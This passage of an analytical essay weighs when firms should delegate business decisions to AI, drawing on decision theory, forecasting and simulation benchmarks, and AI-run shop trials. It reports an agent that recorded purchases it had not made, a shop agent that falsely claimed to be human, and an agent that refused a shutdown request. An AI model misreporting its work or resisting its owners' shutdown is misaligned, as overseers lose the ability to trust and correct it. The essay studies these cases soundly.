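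For the shortlist, the rule puts the system's cost at €2,000 and the recruiter's at €1,350, so the recruiter keeps the job. But this depends on the chain knowing that its recruiters err 12% of the time, and few firms have measured that rate. If the recruiters' rate could also be anywhere from 5% to 20%, their worst case is €2,000 plus €150 of working time, which makes the system €150 cheaper. When a firm knows equally little about both, their worst-case error costs are the same, so the rule picks whichever is cheaper to run. Caution is a reason to prefer the person only if the firm has evidence that the person is reliable.

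A later paper, *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010), makes the same point with an axiom called Caution. Under this axiom, a person prefers an option whose value doesn't depend on how the world turns out, unless there is a compelling case for the uncertain one. Staying at home comes closer to that kind of option than a board's judgment about Portugal does, so caution is an argument against entering, whoever decides.

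Gilboa and colleagues also describe a stricter standard, under which one option is better only if its expected value is at least as high under every probability in the set. Delegating the dairy orders passes that test, so the chain could convince a sceptic. Neither delegating the shortlists nor keeping them with recruiters passes. In *Knightian Decision Theory*, Bewley argues that a person in this position keeps the status quo. That favours recruiters only because they do the job now, and the same reasoning would favour software if it already did the job. Bewley accepts that his theory can't predict which of several acceptable choices someone will make.

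Judging every option by its worst case can sacrifice returns when the worst case is unlikely. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with software agents that repeatedly chose between two gambles, one paying out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying gamble occasionally lost 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, an agent that averaged across worlds but wrongly believed only 1% were risky fell short of the best possible total by about 610 in the median run, while a worst-case agent fell short by about 10. When 99% of worlds were safe, the averaging agent's belief was right and it fell short by 0.4, while the worst-case agent fell short by about 40. In this test, caution protected against a wrong belief, but it led to a shortfall about a hundred times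 larger when the belief was right.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) compares the worst-case approach with one based on regret, meaning how far a choice falls short of the best one in hindsight. Delegating all the shortlists risks a regret of €650 per post if the system turns out to err 20% of the time, while delegating none risks €850 if it errs 5% of the time. Minimizing the maximum regret therefore favours delegating, whereas the worst-case rule favoured not delegating on the same numbers. Manski also shows that splitting the cases does better than delegating all or none. Here the best split gives 57% of posts to the system and 43% to recruiters, which lowers the maximum regret to about €370 per post. A split also gives the chain a year of results from both.

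Like maximin, all these methods consider only listed outcomes, which Manski calls "known unknowns". The worst that could happen to Portugal may therefore be much worse than anything on the list.

### Capping the loss

Even without knowing the error rates, a firm can work out the most it could lose by delegating a decision. In the worst case, the system is always wrong and the person always right, and delegating costs the firm L·(1 − r) − c, where L·(1 − r) is the loss that can't be undone and c is the cost of a human decision. When L·(1 − r) is smaller than c, the firm can delegate whatever the error rates are.

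Suppose the chain lets the system plan a single Portuguese shop. The shop costs €1.5 million, of which the chain could recover €900,000 by selling the equipment and ending the lease early. The chain can therefore lose at most €600,000. If the board would spend €100,000 planning the shop itself, delegating costs at most €500,000 more than having the board decide.

The cap has to hold against events that nobody listed, so it must cover everything the system can commit the chain to, not just its spending. The chain could set up a separate company with €1.5 million in its account and give the system no authority to sign guarantees or leases longer than a year. Later stages need their own caps, and the board should also set a limit for the whole venture at the start. If one shop leads to ten and ten to thirty, each step may look affordable while the total reaches €45 million. Success with one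 shop doesn't show how rivals would respond to thirty, so it doesn't justify giving the system the next twenty-nine.

Raising r also works and is often cheaper than improving the system. If the chain hired department managers on three-month contracts first and could recover 90% of the cost of a bad choice, the break-even error rate for shortlisting would rise from 13.5% to 19.5%, almost the top of the system's range. The chain can also cancel a dairy order at no cost until the lorry leaves, so holding unusual orders until 3 a.m. gives people time to catch them. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) includes reversibility in its scale of autonomy. At the middle level, where an agent begins to act instead of advise, its actions need human approval, a way to undo them or a way to limit the damage. An agent that changes version-controlled code meets this condition because programmers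 can restore the earlier version, but one that controls a chemical process does not.

A firm that counts only its own losses will treat some decisions as reversible that the people affected can't reverse. For example, a job applicant whom the system wrongly rejects doesn't get the job when the firm later changes its software.

### Sorting decisions into types

Managers who don't want to estimate error rates can use a rougher guide. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026) sorts decisions by how clearly data determines the answer (ambiguity) and by how bad and how hard to reverse a mistake would be (risk). The paper comes from MIT CISR, a research centre that member companies help fund. It draws on 30 interviews with executives at nine companies and takes its examples from One NZ, a telecoms company that had more than fifty AI agents running in early 2026.

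| Type | Ambiguity | Risk | Example at One NZ | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Picking customers for a marketing campaign | Automate, with a person watching patterns |
| Consequential | Low | High | Changing a customer's plan | Set guardrails; people handle exceptions |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Drafting campaign ideas | Let staff experiment and choose |
| Strategic | High | High | Balancing network demand and capacity | People lead; AI supplies analysis |

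Risk in this scheme is roughly L·(1 − r), and ambiguity resembles a wide range for p_A. The matrix omits p_H and c, so it can't identify decisions that people make badly and software should take over. One NZ did consider both. It automated some customer requests because having a person answer every question would slow service without necessarily improving the result. It also set one limit in advance, never to give a customer a wrong price, and it starts each agent with a small group of customers.

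The scheme is weakest in its strategic box, which groups repeated decisions with one-off ones. Balancing a network's demand and capacity is hard, but the operator does it repeatedly and can measure the results, so there is a record to judge by. One NZ has been automating more of this work. Opening in a new country falls in the same box, although it happens once and nobody can list its possible outcomes. The advice for both is that people should lead, but this may stop being right for the network once the agents have a good record. The interviews also describe what executives do, without comparing companies that followed the matrix with companies that didn't.

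### Changing the authority as results arrive

A firm can change how much authority it gives an AI system over time. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon 2026) combines the AI's recommendation with one from a method the firm has already validated, using a weight that can vary continuously. For example, if the AI recommends ordering 120 loaves, the old formula gives 100 and the AI's weight is 0.25, the shop orders 105. As evidence comes in, the firm uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about which of several hidden conditions it is in, such as normal trading or a slump. It then picks the weight with the best expected result now and later, after penalties for risk and for departing from the validated method. The AI's stated confidence doesn't affect the weight unless the evidence changes too.

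One penalty grows with what Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk, which multiplies how uncertain the firm is, how sharply its beliefs have just moved, and the loss it expects. Suppose a slump would cost 100 and normal trading nothing. A firm that has steadily put the chance of a slump at 10% scores about 5. If the chance jumps to 50% overnight, the score rises to about 76 and the AI loses authority. But if the chance rises to 99% the next day, the score drops to about 13, because the firm is now nearly certain. The penalty can therefore fall just as the bad news is confirmed, and the firm then has to rely on Dixon's separate penalty for operational risk.

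Dixon tested the policy on simulated investment portfolios against five simpler ones, including fixed weights and a confidence threshold. It scored best in three of four conditions and came a close second when the AI was persistently poor. But the score was based on what the policy was designed to maximise. On risk-adjusted investment returns, it tied with the confidence threshold on average rank. In other simulations with an unreliable AI, the policy kept growth at 5.6% a year, while following the AI alone lost 2.5% a year. With an excellent AI, growth was 6.1% with the policy, 8.9% with the AI alone and 4.7% with the old method, so the policy gave up two thirds of the possible gain over the old method.

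All of this is workable for bread orders, but for the Portugal decision the chain has no validated method to fall back on, no list of hidden conditions and no loss to attach to each. It also can't average Portugal and Poland the way it can order 110 loaves when the options are 100 and 120.

### When the system's aims differ

The rule at the start counts a decision as an error whenever the firm would have wanted a different one, whatever the cause. But it often helps to distinguish a system that misjudges the facts from one that pursues goals other than the firm's, such as the priorities Park found in vendors' models. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) divides the question of when to delegate into the agent's accuracy, its alignment with the owner's values and its reach, meaning the range of problems it can act on.

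An owner can trust an agent with any decision at all or only with a particular kind. Trusting it with any decision is extremely demanding. Even if the agent shares her values, she must be ready to adopt its expectations, whatever they are. If it expects a shop to earn at least €1 million, then on learning this she must expect at least €1 million too, and the same goes for every other quantity. If its values might differ from hers, she must also agree with its preferences once she learns them. No employer trusts an employee that far, and a firm doesn't need to trust an agent that far either.

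Trusting an agent with one kind of decision takes much less. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, an owner can open a box that holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal chances. The average is −$12.50, so she leaves it shut and gets nothing. An agent can rule out one of the three wrong values before deciding. But it weighs money by its square root, so it underrates the big loss and sometimes opens the box when she wouldn't. It still earns her about $23 on average. An agent with the same information and her own values would earn about $29, so misalignment costs her $6, but she still does much better by delegating. Herrmann and colleagues also find that she should delegate if she has to pay a $50 fee, but they credit the agent for avoiding losses that the fee has made larger, and she would actually lose about $27 on average.

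The range of options an agent can reach can matter more than either. In another example, the owner and agent think alike, but the agent has access to five boxes and the owner to three. Because the two extra boxes are good, the agent earns 1.9 per box on average and the owner 0.67. An ordering agent that compares thousands of suppliers overnight has the same kind of advantage, but if it can also sign five-year contracts, it can reach much worse options too.

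The theory assumes the owner can assign probabilities to the agent's beliefs and values and to the problems it will face. A firm can learn some of this by trial and error, and in early simulations a learning method found the better choice between delegating and not. Herrmann and colleagues add that trial and error helps less as the stakes rise. They offer their formal calculation for one-off decisions, but owners are least able to supply the probabilities for those.

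### Terms written in advance

In *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, Holmström (2026) proposes that firms write a "delegation contract" for each agent in each recurring process. The contract is an internal record, not a legal agreement, of what the agent may and may not do, what evidence it needs before acting, when it must stop and ask, and when the firm must approve the arrangement again. Firms don't need to estimate any probabilities to write one.

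Holmström argues that AI ability is uneven, so success at one step is weak evidence about the next. In his example, an agent in a billing department begins by drafting replies that staff check and send. Then someone adds a button that sends the draft with one click, and someone else lets the agent update the customer's record. The agent now has some authority that nobody decided to give it. Under a contract, it could send standard answers about an invoice's status when the records match, but it would have to stop if a customer mentioned hardship or fraud, and it could never waive a fee. Holmström thinks the most dangerous agent is one that performs well without written terms, because its success tempts the firm to use it more widely.

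Letting an agent send what it previously only drafted requires a new decision each time, and a change of model, policy or data should prompt a review. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that an agent's authority should rise and fall with current evidence. It also warns firms not to assume that an agent will recognise exceptional circumstances and hold back, as a trusted employee might.

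That warning shows where radical uncertainty affects a contract. A list of situations in which the agent must stop covers only those that somebody thought of. Suppose the chain's ordering agent must stop if a supplier recalls its milk, and a rumour spreads online that the milk is contaminated. There is no recall, so the agent keeps ordering, whereas a shop manager might have phoned head office. By contrast, a list of what the agent may do rules out anything that nobody thought of. If the agent may order only from approved dairies, up to 120% of last month's volume and no more than two days ahead, the chain will lose at most two days' milk.

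Holmström considers contracts necessary but not sufficient for irreversible financial or legal decisions, which would also need further testing and formal controls. He considers them unnecessary for one-off brainstorming, where the AI's output can't become the firm's action without substantial human work. This exemption covers an AI system that writes a single memo recommending Portugal, even if the directors follow the memo exactly.

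## How well AI systems make business decisions with uncertain outcomes

A board can't check an AI system's recommendation of Portugal in advance, but it can look at how such systems have done on other uncertain business questions. Since 2025, researchers have had them forecast how new ventures would do, manage simulated companies and run real shops. Two of the models that most clearly beat experienced managers at forecasting did worse than business students at running a simulated company.

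### Forecasting thirty Kickstarter campaigns

The most careful comparison of AI models with people is *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026). Models and people predicted which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pledges money to fund proposed products. All 30 projects were based in the United States, sought at least $10,000 and launched after every model's training data ended. They made their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the projects were still raising money. The researchers published the predictions before the results came in, so nobody could have looked up the answers.

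All the forecasts were based on the same summaries of about 500 words. GPT-5 wrote these from the campaign pages, leaving out the product's name, the website, the money raised so far and the backers' comments. Each of 19 models compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons per model. For each comparison, the model wrote a short analysis and picked the project it predicted would raise more. Each model's ranking ordered the projects by their number of wins, out of a possible 58.

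346 managers recruited online each judged three pairs of projects, and the researchers combined their choices into one ranking. That count excludes people who seemed to be using AI or failed attention checks. Three investors, all current or recent MBA students with backgrounds such as banking, consulting or venture capital, ranked all 30 projects from printed summaries while on camera. Each earned $400, and the most accurate earned another $400.

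The main measure was a rank correlation, which shows how closely two orderings of the same list agree. It is 1 if the orderings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If n is the number of projects and d is the gap between a project's predicted place and its actual place, then

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² ÷ (n·(n² − 1))

If a forecaster ranks five ventures correctly except for swapping first with second and fourth with fifth, four ventures are each one place off. The sum of the squared gaps, Σd², is then 4, and the rank correlation ρ is 1 − 24 ÷ 120, or 0.8. Squaring the gaps makes one large miss count for more than several small ones that add up to the same distance. The same formula can convert a correlation for 30 projects into a typical miss, the square root of the average d².

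| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Typical miss, in places | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 6.2 | 79% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 | 6.6 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 9.1 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 11.0 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 12.0 | 52% |
| Random order | 0 | 12.2 | 50% |

Comparing the best of 19 models with the best of three investors slightly favors the models, but the models' average score of 0.51 was also higher than the best investor's. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked near the bottom of the models, although both did well on most other tests at the time. With only 30 projects, the gap between Gemini and the best investor is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.063), while the gap between Gemini and the managers is clearly significant (p = 0.001).

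The managers' result is weak evidence about crowds. Their 1,038 judgments covered 435 pairs, so each pair got two or three votes, and no manager read more than six of the 30 summaries. The three investors were also early in their careers, and nobody knows who the best judges of new ventures are.

Rank correlation gives the same weight to ranking two failures in the wrong order as to ranking a failure above a hit, but investors care mostly about hits. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, and two of them, a control ring for heavy keyboard users and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 69% of all the money. Csaszar and colleagues therefore also measured how much each forecaster's top five projects raised as a percentage of what the real top five raised. The managers' combined ranking scored 85% and eleven models scored more than 83%, but the best investor scored 50%. Since the ring and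 the vacuum cleaner account for 78% of the real top five's money, the score depends mostly on whether forecasters had both in their top five.

Combining forecasts rarely helped. Gemini's ranking merged with the best investor's scored 0.67, and the three best models together scored about 0.69, both below Gemini alone. Gemini merged with GPT-5 mini scored 0.77, but the gain was small and could be luck. The human-AI teams were only merged rankings. No person saw a model's forecast before making their own, unlike in experiments where people work with AI advice.

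From this, Csaszar and colleagues infer that a firm does better to choose the best single model than to average several. But they could identify the best model only after the campaigns had closed. On a second set of 26 campaigns, which only the models ranked, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 0.69 and Gemini 0.63. The models' order of performance in the first set had a correlation of just 0.54 with their order in the second. A firm choosing in advance might well pick a mediocre model, and averaging gives some protection against that.

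Newer models may do better still. In the tournament, models that scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, also forecast better, and scores on that exam have since risen a great deal. But *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026), the University of Michigan's account from May 2026, still gives the 2025 results. In it, Csaszar stops short of calling them a "chess moment" for strategy, comparable to a computer's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997.

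### How much of the result a simple rule explains

None of these Kickstarter products was in the models' training data, which suggests that AI can do more than repeat what it was trained on. But new gadgets resemble old ones, and Kickstarter has hosted many campaigns, so a forecaster can base predictions on similar past ones.

The amounts that Csaszar and colleagues list show how well product type alone predicts the ranking of projects. Thirteen of the 30 projects were physical products, and the other 17 were apps, websites or other software. Ranking every physical product above every piece of software, and guessing at random within each group, would have put about 69% of pairs in the right order, slightly more than the best investor and far more than the managers. Such a rule is easy to find after seeing the results, but the same rule also gets about 67% of pairs right in the second set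 of campaigns.

Gemini's 79% is well above that, so it must also have been telling good projects from bad ones within categories such as gadgets or apps. Still, the tournament is closer to an insurer's problem than to the Portuguese one. The result is a sum of money known within weeks, the possible kinds of result are clear in advance, and no rival changes plans because of the forecast. The sum also measures popularity with backers, not whether the company later delivers the product or makes a profit.

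Csaszar and colleagues accept most of this. They suggest using models as a first filter when many proposals arrive in a standard form, such as applications to a venture fund or ideas for research projects. The grocery chain could use a model this way to rank fifty ready meals.

### Eight years at a battery company

Making a series of decisions that affect one another is a different task from ranking proposals. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, had 34 language models, 21 commercial and 13 open-source, play a teaching game called Back Bay Battery. The player manages a fictional battery maker for eight years. At first, an established technology brings in about 80% of revenue and a new one, the supercapacitor, about 20%.

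Each year the model reads sales figures, customer preferences and market news, then returns 14 numbers: a sales forecast, a price and five research budgets for each of the two technologies. Total research spending can't exceed 3% of forecast revenue. Managers lose their job if sales fall 50% below forecast in any year, if they miss the forecast by more than 20% for over three years, or if they make losses three years running. Around the fourth year, the old batteries begin to face cheap foreign competition. Supercapacitor sales can more than replace the lost battery sales, but only after several years of steady investment in the qualities customers want. Managers can miss this growth by investing too little, or run out of money by investing too much too early.

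Language models' training data may include advice on how to win this game, because business schools have used it for years. When Allen and McDonald asked six models to explain it, four gave detailed descriptions that matched public teaching notes. The researchers therefore disguised the game by renaming the company "EnergyCo" and the supercapacitor the "Quantum Storage Cell", and by rewriting the introductory briefing. None of the six models could then give useful advice about "the EnergyCo simulation". That check is fairly weak, since the models had only an invented name to go on, and a model playing the disguised game might still recognise the situation. Prior knowledge of the game would raise every model's score, but Allen and McDonald argue that it probably wouldn't change the models' ranking much.

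The comparison group was the first attempts of 249 second-year MBA students between 2018 and 2025. The students played at home for an hour or two, as part of a course that covered new technologies displacing old ones. Their average profit was $62 million, with a standard deviation of about $80 million.

The score is an equal-weighted average of total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology, each rescaled so that the worst run gets 0 and the best gets 1. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did badly. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the student average. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the student average, although they were stronger on most other tests. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 also scored below it when Allen and McDonald ran them in December 2025. The open-source models mostly did much worse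 than the commercial ones.

The weaker frontier models made good profits from the old batteries and neglected the new ones. GPT-5 explained one decision as "Pause all QSC R&D due to long lead times", where QSC was the disguised name for the supercapacitor. Some of these runs ended early because the model was fired as manager, but the pattern was similar in an easier version without firing. When Allen and McDonald told the models to concentrate on the new technology, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly, but o3-mini did much worse because it overspent on supercapacitors and was fired sooner.

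Whether GPT-5 played badly depends partly on the owners' goals, which the standard instructions didn't specify. For example, one run might score 0.9 on profit, 0.3 on revenue and 0.1 on the new technology, while another scores 0.6 on all three. With equal weights, the second run scores higher overall, 0.60 to 0.43. If the owners give profit 70% of the weight and the other two 15% each, the first scores higher, 0.69 to 0.60. An owner planning to sell the company's assets in year eight might prefer the first run, but one who wants the company to survive would not.

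The game is less uncertain than it seems to a first-time player. The same decisions always produce the same results, and every model faced the same fictional industry, which the designers had set up so that patient investment in supercapacitors pays off. If they had made supercapacitors flop, pausing the research would have been the right decision. So the game can't distinguish a model that judges new technologies well from one that simply tends to invest in them. The students had a similar advantage, because their course had prepared them for this scenario.

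GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also among the leaders in the Kickstarter tournament. A system that ranks other people's products well may still manage a research budget badly, so a firm shouldn't choose a system for one of these tasks because it scored well on the other.

### Trading in a simulated market

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a wider task. The researchers, mostly at Alibaba, built a simulated market in which an agent starts with $80,000, buys goods from suppliers and sells them to businesses abroad. Products, prices, minimum orders and delivery times come from real listings on Alibaba.com. The agent has more than 60 tools for finding suppliers, setting prices, advertising, answering buyers and getting permits. Competitors' prices and tariffs change as it trades, and some of the rumours it hears are false.

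Fifteen models played ten times each at their highest reasoning settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished with an average of $188,488, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were also in the leading group. MiniMax M2.5 came last with $20,856. The models lost money in 51% of runs, and only four kept their starting capital intact in every run.

| Model | Capital put to work | Stock sold | Average margin on orders | Fines per run |
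|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 199% | 66% | 52% | $2,900 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 167% | 94% | 39% | Under $100 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 150% | 76% | 49% | $0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 22% | 55% | 18% | $25,000 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31% | 39% | 12% | $51,800 |

The leaders reinvested their sales proceeds, spending more in total than their starting capital, so the newest models weren't simply too timid, as GPT-5 had been with the batteries. They succeeded with different strategies. Gemini wrote a program that calculated the delivery cost to each country and rejected any price with a margin below 15%, while GPT-5.6 Sol accepted thinner margins and sold nearly everything.

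Weak models mostly failed at tasks that required little foresight. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 charged the same price in every country although it had identified differences in delivery costs, and it sold 98 of its 142 orders below cost. Its fines for trading without permits averaged nearly two thirds of its starting capital. Some models did one thing well but failed at others. Claude Opus 4.8 turned 84% of buyers' inquiries into sales, the highest rate of any model, but used only 79% of its capital and earned a negligible return on advertising.

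A good agent can recover from a bad decision. In one run, GPT-5.5 had no cash on day 19 and about $90,000 tied up in stock, some of which was barely selling. It stopped its own purchasing program, sold off the slow-moving goods, passed freight and tariff costs to buyers and suspended advertising. A firm deciding whether to delegate will want to know both an agent's average result and how quickly it recovers, because quick recovery limits the losses from a wrong decision.

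The best strategy written by human experts ended with $436,195, more than twice Gemini's average. It is a program that updates its estimates of demand as sales come in, using only information the agents could see. But Pan and colleagues, who wrote it, also designed the market, so they were bound to have a good idea of which information matters. No human trader played, so the test can't show whether the models do better or worse than the people who run such businesses.

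The researchers' own checks show that the simulated market leaves little to guess for anyone who reads its public signals carefully. Those signals recover the hidden ranking of opportunities with a correlation of 0.972 and identify the strongest country for a product category 93% of the time. A policy that priced goods at full cost plus a margin ended $50,300 ahead of the better of two careless pricing policies, while verifying market rumours before acting was worth only $6,600 more than believing all of them. The score seems to depend mostly on diligence and arithmetic, which are valuable in a trading firm but aren't enough to predict how Portuguese rivals would respond.

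### A chief executive with four advisers

Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, test models on a task closer to a board's work. In each of 13 scenarios, a model plays the chief executive of an invented company and moves capital between its divisions after reading conflicting advice from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing. Fixed rules score each plan out of 100 for weighing the advice, being as bold as the situation allows, taking earlier decisions into account and staying within limits on what the company can move.

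| Model | Overall score | Plans within the limits | Plans not bold enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 27B | 73.9 | 13 of 13 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.9 | 13 of 13 | 4 |
| Qwen-Plus | 67.2 | 12 of 13 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65.8 | 11 of 13 | 4 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 63.9 | 11 of 13 | 5 |

All five models were much better at handling the limits than at choosing how much money to move, and their most common mistake was moving too little. In one scenario, a division's market is growing fast, but the company has heavy debts and only 8.2 months of cash. The marketing chief wants to shift 20–25% of capital to that division, while the finance chief fears trouble with the lenders. GPT-OSS-20B moved 12% and scored 85. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the marketing chief almost entirely, moving 21%, and scored 54. In another scenario, a shock has cut a favoured division's market by 35%. Claude moved only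 3% away from that division and scored 35, while Qwen-Plus moved 22% and scored 88.

The scores measure how closely a plan matched the range the designers considered acceptable. The test doesn't simulate what happens to the company afterwards, so no outcome could prove the designers wrong. A real chief executive who moved 21% might have saved or sunk the company, and two experienced executives might disagree about which was more likely. Each model also played each scenario only once. The hardest group contains three scenarios, in which Nemotron, the weakest model overall, scored 86 and Gemma, the strongest, scored 64. Because the test had no human players and included only small or older models, it is more useful as a list of mistakes to watch for than as a measure of what AI can do now.

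### Shops run by AI agents

When researchers test an AI system in a real business, they can't decide in advance what counts as the right answer. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the AI evaluation firm Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, and employees persuaded Claude to sell tungsten cubes at a heavy loss. At one point Claude insisted that it was a human in a blue blazer.

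In December 2025 Anthropic published results from a second phase of its shop experiment, which used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and added shops in New York and London. According to The Decoder, the business now made a profit, but people could still manipulate the agent and it still made legal errors. Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that people also quickly manipulated a similar machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom.

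Andon Labs then tried larger businesses. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an agent called Luna chooses the goods, sets prices, deals with suppliers and hires the human staff who serve customers and restock the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). Luna's mistakes included buying too many candles. Andon Labs later opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove, then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until staff pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas displayed such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf (Willison, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, 2026).

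Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks people couldn't run the office vending business much better than the AI did as of June 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He says the café in Sweden and the shop in San Francisco are harder to run because they involve staff, contractors and city officials. He estimates that AI could replace a whole vending company now, a company like Walmart in two years and a health care company in five. The café passed a labour inspection. The article doesn't include profits for the café or the shop, or any comparison with a human manager.

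About 25 Fortune journalists also tried to break an Andon agent called Vendo, which had to buy supplies for a conference. It refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that claimed official approval, the kind of trick that had caused the first office shop heavy losses. But dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them, and then ordered everything the night before the event. A firm that relied on the agent's own records to supervise it would have thought the purchases were on track.

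One journalist asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a person, and it refused. This was reasonable because the journalist was a customer, and a shop manager wouldn't resign at a shopper's suggestion. Refusing the same request from Andon Labs would matter far more, since the owners' right to withdraw authority means little if the agent can ignore it.

These trials contain more real uncertainty than any simulation, because nobody listed the possible events beforehand. A simulation's designer probably wouldn't have thought of the exploding eggs. But most of the agents' decisions were small and frequent, and people at Andon Labs had already made the decision most like the Portugal one, whether to open a shop or café. There are also too few businesses to separate skill from luck. Some customers presumably came because an AI was in charge, and AI-run cafés couldn't count on that if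 they became common.

Andon Labs kept some risks out of the agents' control. It legally employs the two full-time staff at Andon Market and guarantees their pay. The trials therefore show what an agent does in a business whose owner has already limited the possible damage, as a careful firm would when starting out.

### Testing a decision that happens once

Knight thought that employers deal with unique decisions by judging the person who makes them, and researchers can judge an AI system in the same way. They would ask it for the probabilities of many unrelated one-off events, then compare its forecasts with what happened. If it gives a 70% chance to each of 100 events, about 70 should happen. A common score averages the squared gap between each forecast and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Forecasts of 70% that come true 70% of the time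 score 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Such a test needs forecasts that nobody can change later and events that the model can't have read about. The Kickstarter tournament had both. The test should also compare the system with a crude rule, such as ranking physical products above apps. If the rule does nearly as well, the questions belonged to a reference class. Questions on which every simple rule fails are a better test of judgment.

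Even if the system scores very well, the board must still judge whether the 100 events were enough like Portugal for the record to apply, and it can't settle that by counting. A poor record is easier to use, because the board has no reason to trust five-year forecasts from a system that can't forecast well when the answers come quickly.

Yes-or-no questions also give the system the possible outcomes, so they test its judgment about unknown odds but not its judgment under radical uncertainty. To test the latter, the board could ask the system and the directors to write separate lists of what might upset the Portuguese plan. Three years later, the board could count how many of the events that forced a change of plan were on each list. Both lists would need the same maximum length, because otherwise the system could score higher just by listing more possibilities.

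Simulations could test some of this much sooner if their designers stopped using one fixed world. Allen and McDonald propose generating many scenarios with different market structures and letting models compete against each other or against people. The new technology should fail in some of these scenarios. A separate team could also add surprises that the instructions don't hint at, since even a simulation with fixed rules can present a player with something it hadn't considered. An older experiment suggests this would be revealing. Heise's *AI as boss* reports that researchers at Cambridge's business school had 344 students and bank managers play a simulation of the American car industry, and that GPT-4o beat them on many measures but coped badly with unexpected events. GPT-4o is now several generations behind, so the experiment would be worth repeating.

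Testing choices is harder than testing forecasts, because a firm sees the result of only the option it takes. Petersson advises companies to let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business alongside the real one and see where it fails. This works well for nightly orders but less well for large decisions. Suppose the grocery chain makes twelve large decisions in ten years, and the AI would have chosen differently in four. The chain learns how the board's choices turned out in those four cases, but never how the AI's would have. If the board enters Portugal against the AI's advice and loses €30 million, that is some evidence for the AI, but staying out might have cost more.

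Researchers could avoid this problem by taking many firms that face a one-off decision and randomly assigning half to follow the AI's recommendation while the rest decide as usual. If the AI raised the chance of success from 40% to 50%, a large improvement, the trial would need about 390 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The results would take years, and by then much newer systems would be available. Few boards would let chance determine whether they follow an AI's advice on a €50 million investment, so the trial would probably have to use smaller decisions, such as where a café owner opens a second café.

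## What happened when firms automated decisions

Trials of AI advice on large, one-off decisions may be years away, but firms have long used software to make smaller, more frequent decisions, many of them about their own staff. The use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers is called algorithmic management, and it affects far more people than shops run by AI agents do.

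### How common software managers are

*Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports an OECD survey of 6,047 mid-level managers in six countries. The managers said whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of tool. Four instruct workers, for example by setting schedules; seven monitor things such as working speed, location or the tone of phone calls; and four evaluate workers by setting targets, keeping leaderboards, or rewarding or sanctioning performance.

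| Share of firms using tools that | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitor workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluate workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Do any of these | 90% | 79% | 40% |

The totals are high partly because the definition is broad. A tool counts even if it uses no AI or only collects data about workers, so an electronic time clock might qualify. More than three quarters of the American managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15 types of tool, while most Japanese adopters had only one.

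According to the OECD's summary, 60% of managers thought the tools improved their decisions, mainly because they had more information, decided faster and had more autonomy. These are managers' opinions of their own work. American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while European and Japanese managers more often saw no effect or an increase.

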